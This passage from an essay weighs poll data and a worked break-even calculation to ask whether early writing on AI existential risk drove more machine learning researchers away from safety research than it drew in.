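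The AI Impacts polls are more informative. They show that support for safety research rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. A separate 2019 poll of machine learning researchers, worded differently, already found a strong majority in favour of giving it priority, so much of the rise may have come before large language models were famous. Support rose by only one point between the AI Impacts poll in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and the next one in October 2023. This is evidence against the view that progress in AI changed researchers' minds, although the 2023 poll covered more conferences, which could have hidden a change. The median researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout.

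The two columns may be compatible because researchers came to approve of a version of safety research that had little to do with extinction. AI Impacts defined the term broadly enough to include making models easier to interpret, policy work, and proofs that software behaves as specified. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about the risk, describes what reached mainstream AI research as a "sanitized" version, free of existential risk. According to the memoir, worry about existential risk kept "an aura of taboo" into the 2020s, and researchers who held it would drop hints to see how others reacted. This is one participant's impression, and someone who spent twelve years in those arguments is likely to remember the rebuffs more than the agreement.

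Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers that had a similar result. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. That figure may leave out some who take the risk seriously, since a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. But the result suggests that any lasting damage from the early writing would be in attitudes to extinction, since safety research in general is now popular.

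None of these polls can show what caused the opinions. The supposed damage happened between 2008 and 2014, but nobody polled machine learning researchers in 2007, so there is no baseline for measuring a fall. Most of the people who answered in 2023 also hadn't answered in 2016. The field grew enormously in between, and many of the newcomers were schoolchildren when the Sequences appeared. A professor put off in 2010 could have stayed put off while younger colleagues who never formed that impression changed the average.

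The polls also can't be used to separate the effect of the early writing from that of other events. Between 2014 and 2022 researchers saw *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference, "Concrete Problems", safety teams at famous companies, new grants and much better AI systems, and any of these could have raised support. Without the early writing, support might have risen faster or not at all, and the polls are consistent with either. They also measure opinion, which Hobbhahn found rarely leads people to change what they work on.

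### How many lost recruits would cancel the gain

The real numbers are missing, but an example with invented ones shows how large the loss would need to be to cancel the gain. Suppose the early writing drew 200 people into safety research, half of whom would have come anyway, so the gain was 100 people. Suppose it also put off 2,000 others, most of whom would never have worked on safety however well anybody had presented it. The loss equals the gain if 100 of those 2,000, or 5%, would otherwise have joined.

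People who are put off may also come round later. If they join eight years late in a career of thirty years, each of them costs the field 8/30 of a career, or about 27%. It then takes about 375 such people to cancel the gain, and 375 is about 19% of 2,000. In general, if the writing drew in *N* people, a share *a* of whom would have come anyway, and put off *M* people, each of whom lost a share *d* of a career, the break-even share is

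*p* = *N*(1 − *a*) / (*M* × *d*).

If more than a fraction *p* of those put off would otherwise have joined the field, the writing drove away more researchers than it drew in.

The break-even share depends heavily on the assumptions. If each person put off was worth three recruits, perhaps because some were professors who would have trained students, the share falls from 5% to under 2%. The 100 who would have come anyway may also have come sooner because of the writing. If they came three years early, that adds 100 × 3/30, or ten careers, to the gain and raises the share to 5.5%. The calculation leaves out any speeding up of AI development by companies that the early writing helped to start.

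Even now, when the jobs are well paid and the subject is in the news, a typical machine learning researcher probably has less than a 5% chance of working on safety full time. The AI Impacts poll of 2023 had a 15% response rate, which means it went to about 18,500 authors. The 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025 equal about 3% of that number, and some of them don't publish at the conferences the poll covered. In 2010 the chance would have been lower still, because there was almost nowhere to do the work. Lightcone's head says that as late as 2017, understanding the field from its public writings took over 200 hours, if it was possible at all. The people put off may not have been typical, though. Somebody who read enough about superintelligence to dislike the way people wrote about it was at least curious, and might have been more likely than most to join.

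The figure of 2,000 is just as uncertain. In 2012 the leading machine learning conference accepted fewer than 400 papers, so it probably had little more than a thousand authors that year. Field found that few researchers recognise the early writers' terms, which suggests that most of those authors had not read enough to be put off. If only 300 people were put off, a third of them would have had to be lost recruits for the writing to break even, which is hard to believe. Counting everyone who picked up the subject's bad reputation second-hand could raise the number to 10,000, which would lower the break-even share to 1%.

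Much of the disagreement about harm is therefore about how far a reputation spreads among people who have not read the texts behind it, and nobody has measured that. Nobody has counted the people put off either, or asked them what they would have worked on instead. The number drawn in is also a guess, though a better one. Open Philanthropy rightly asked its respondents whether something else would have had the same effect on them, but people can hardly know the answer. Someone could still sample authors at random from the conference programmes of 2008 to 2014 and ask whether they had heard of the subject, whether they had ever considered working on it, and what stopped them. Their memories would be more than a decade old, and some would by now have reasons to remember being sympathetic, but it would be the first sample to include people who were put off.
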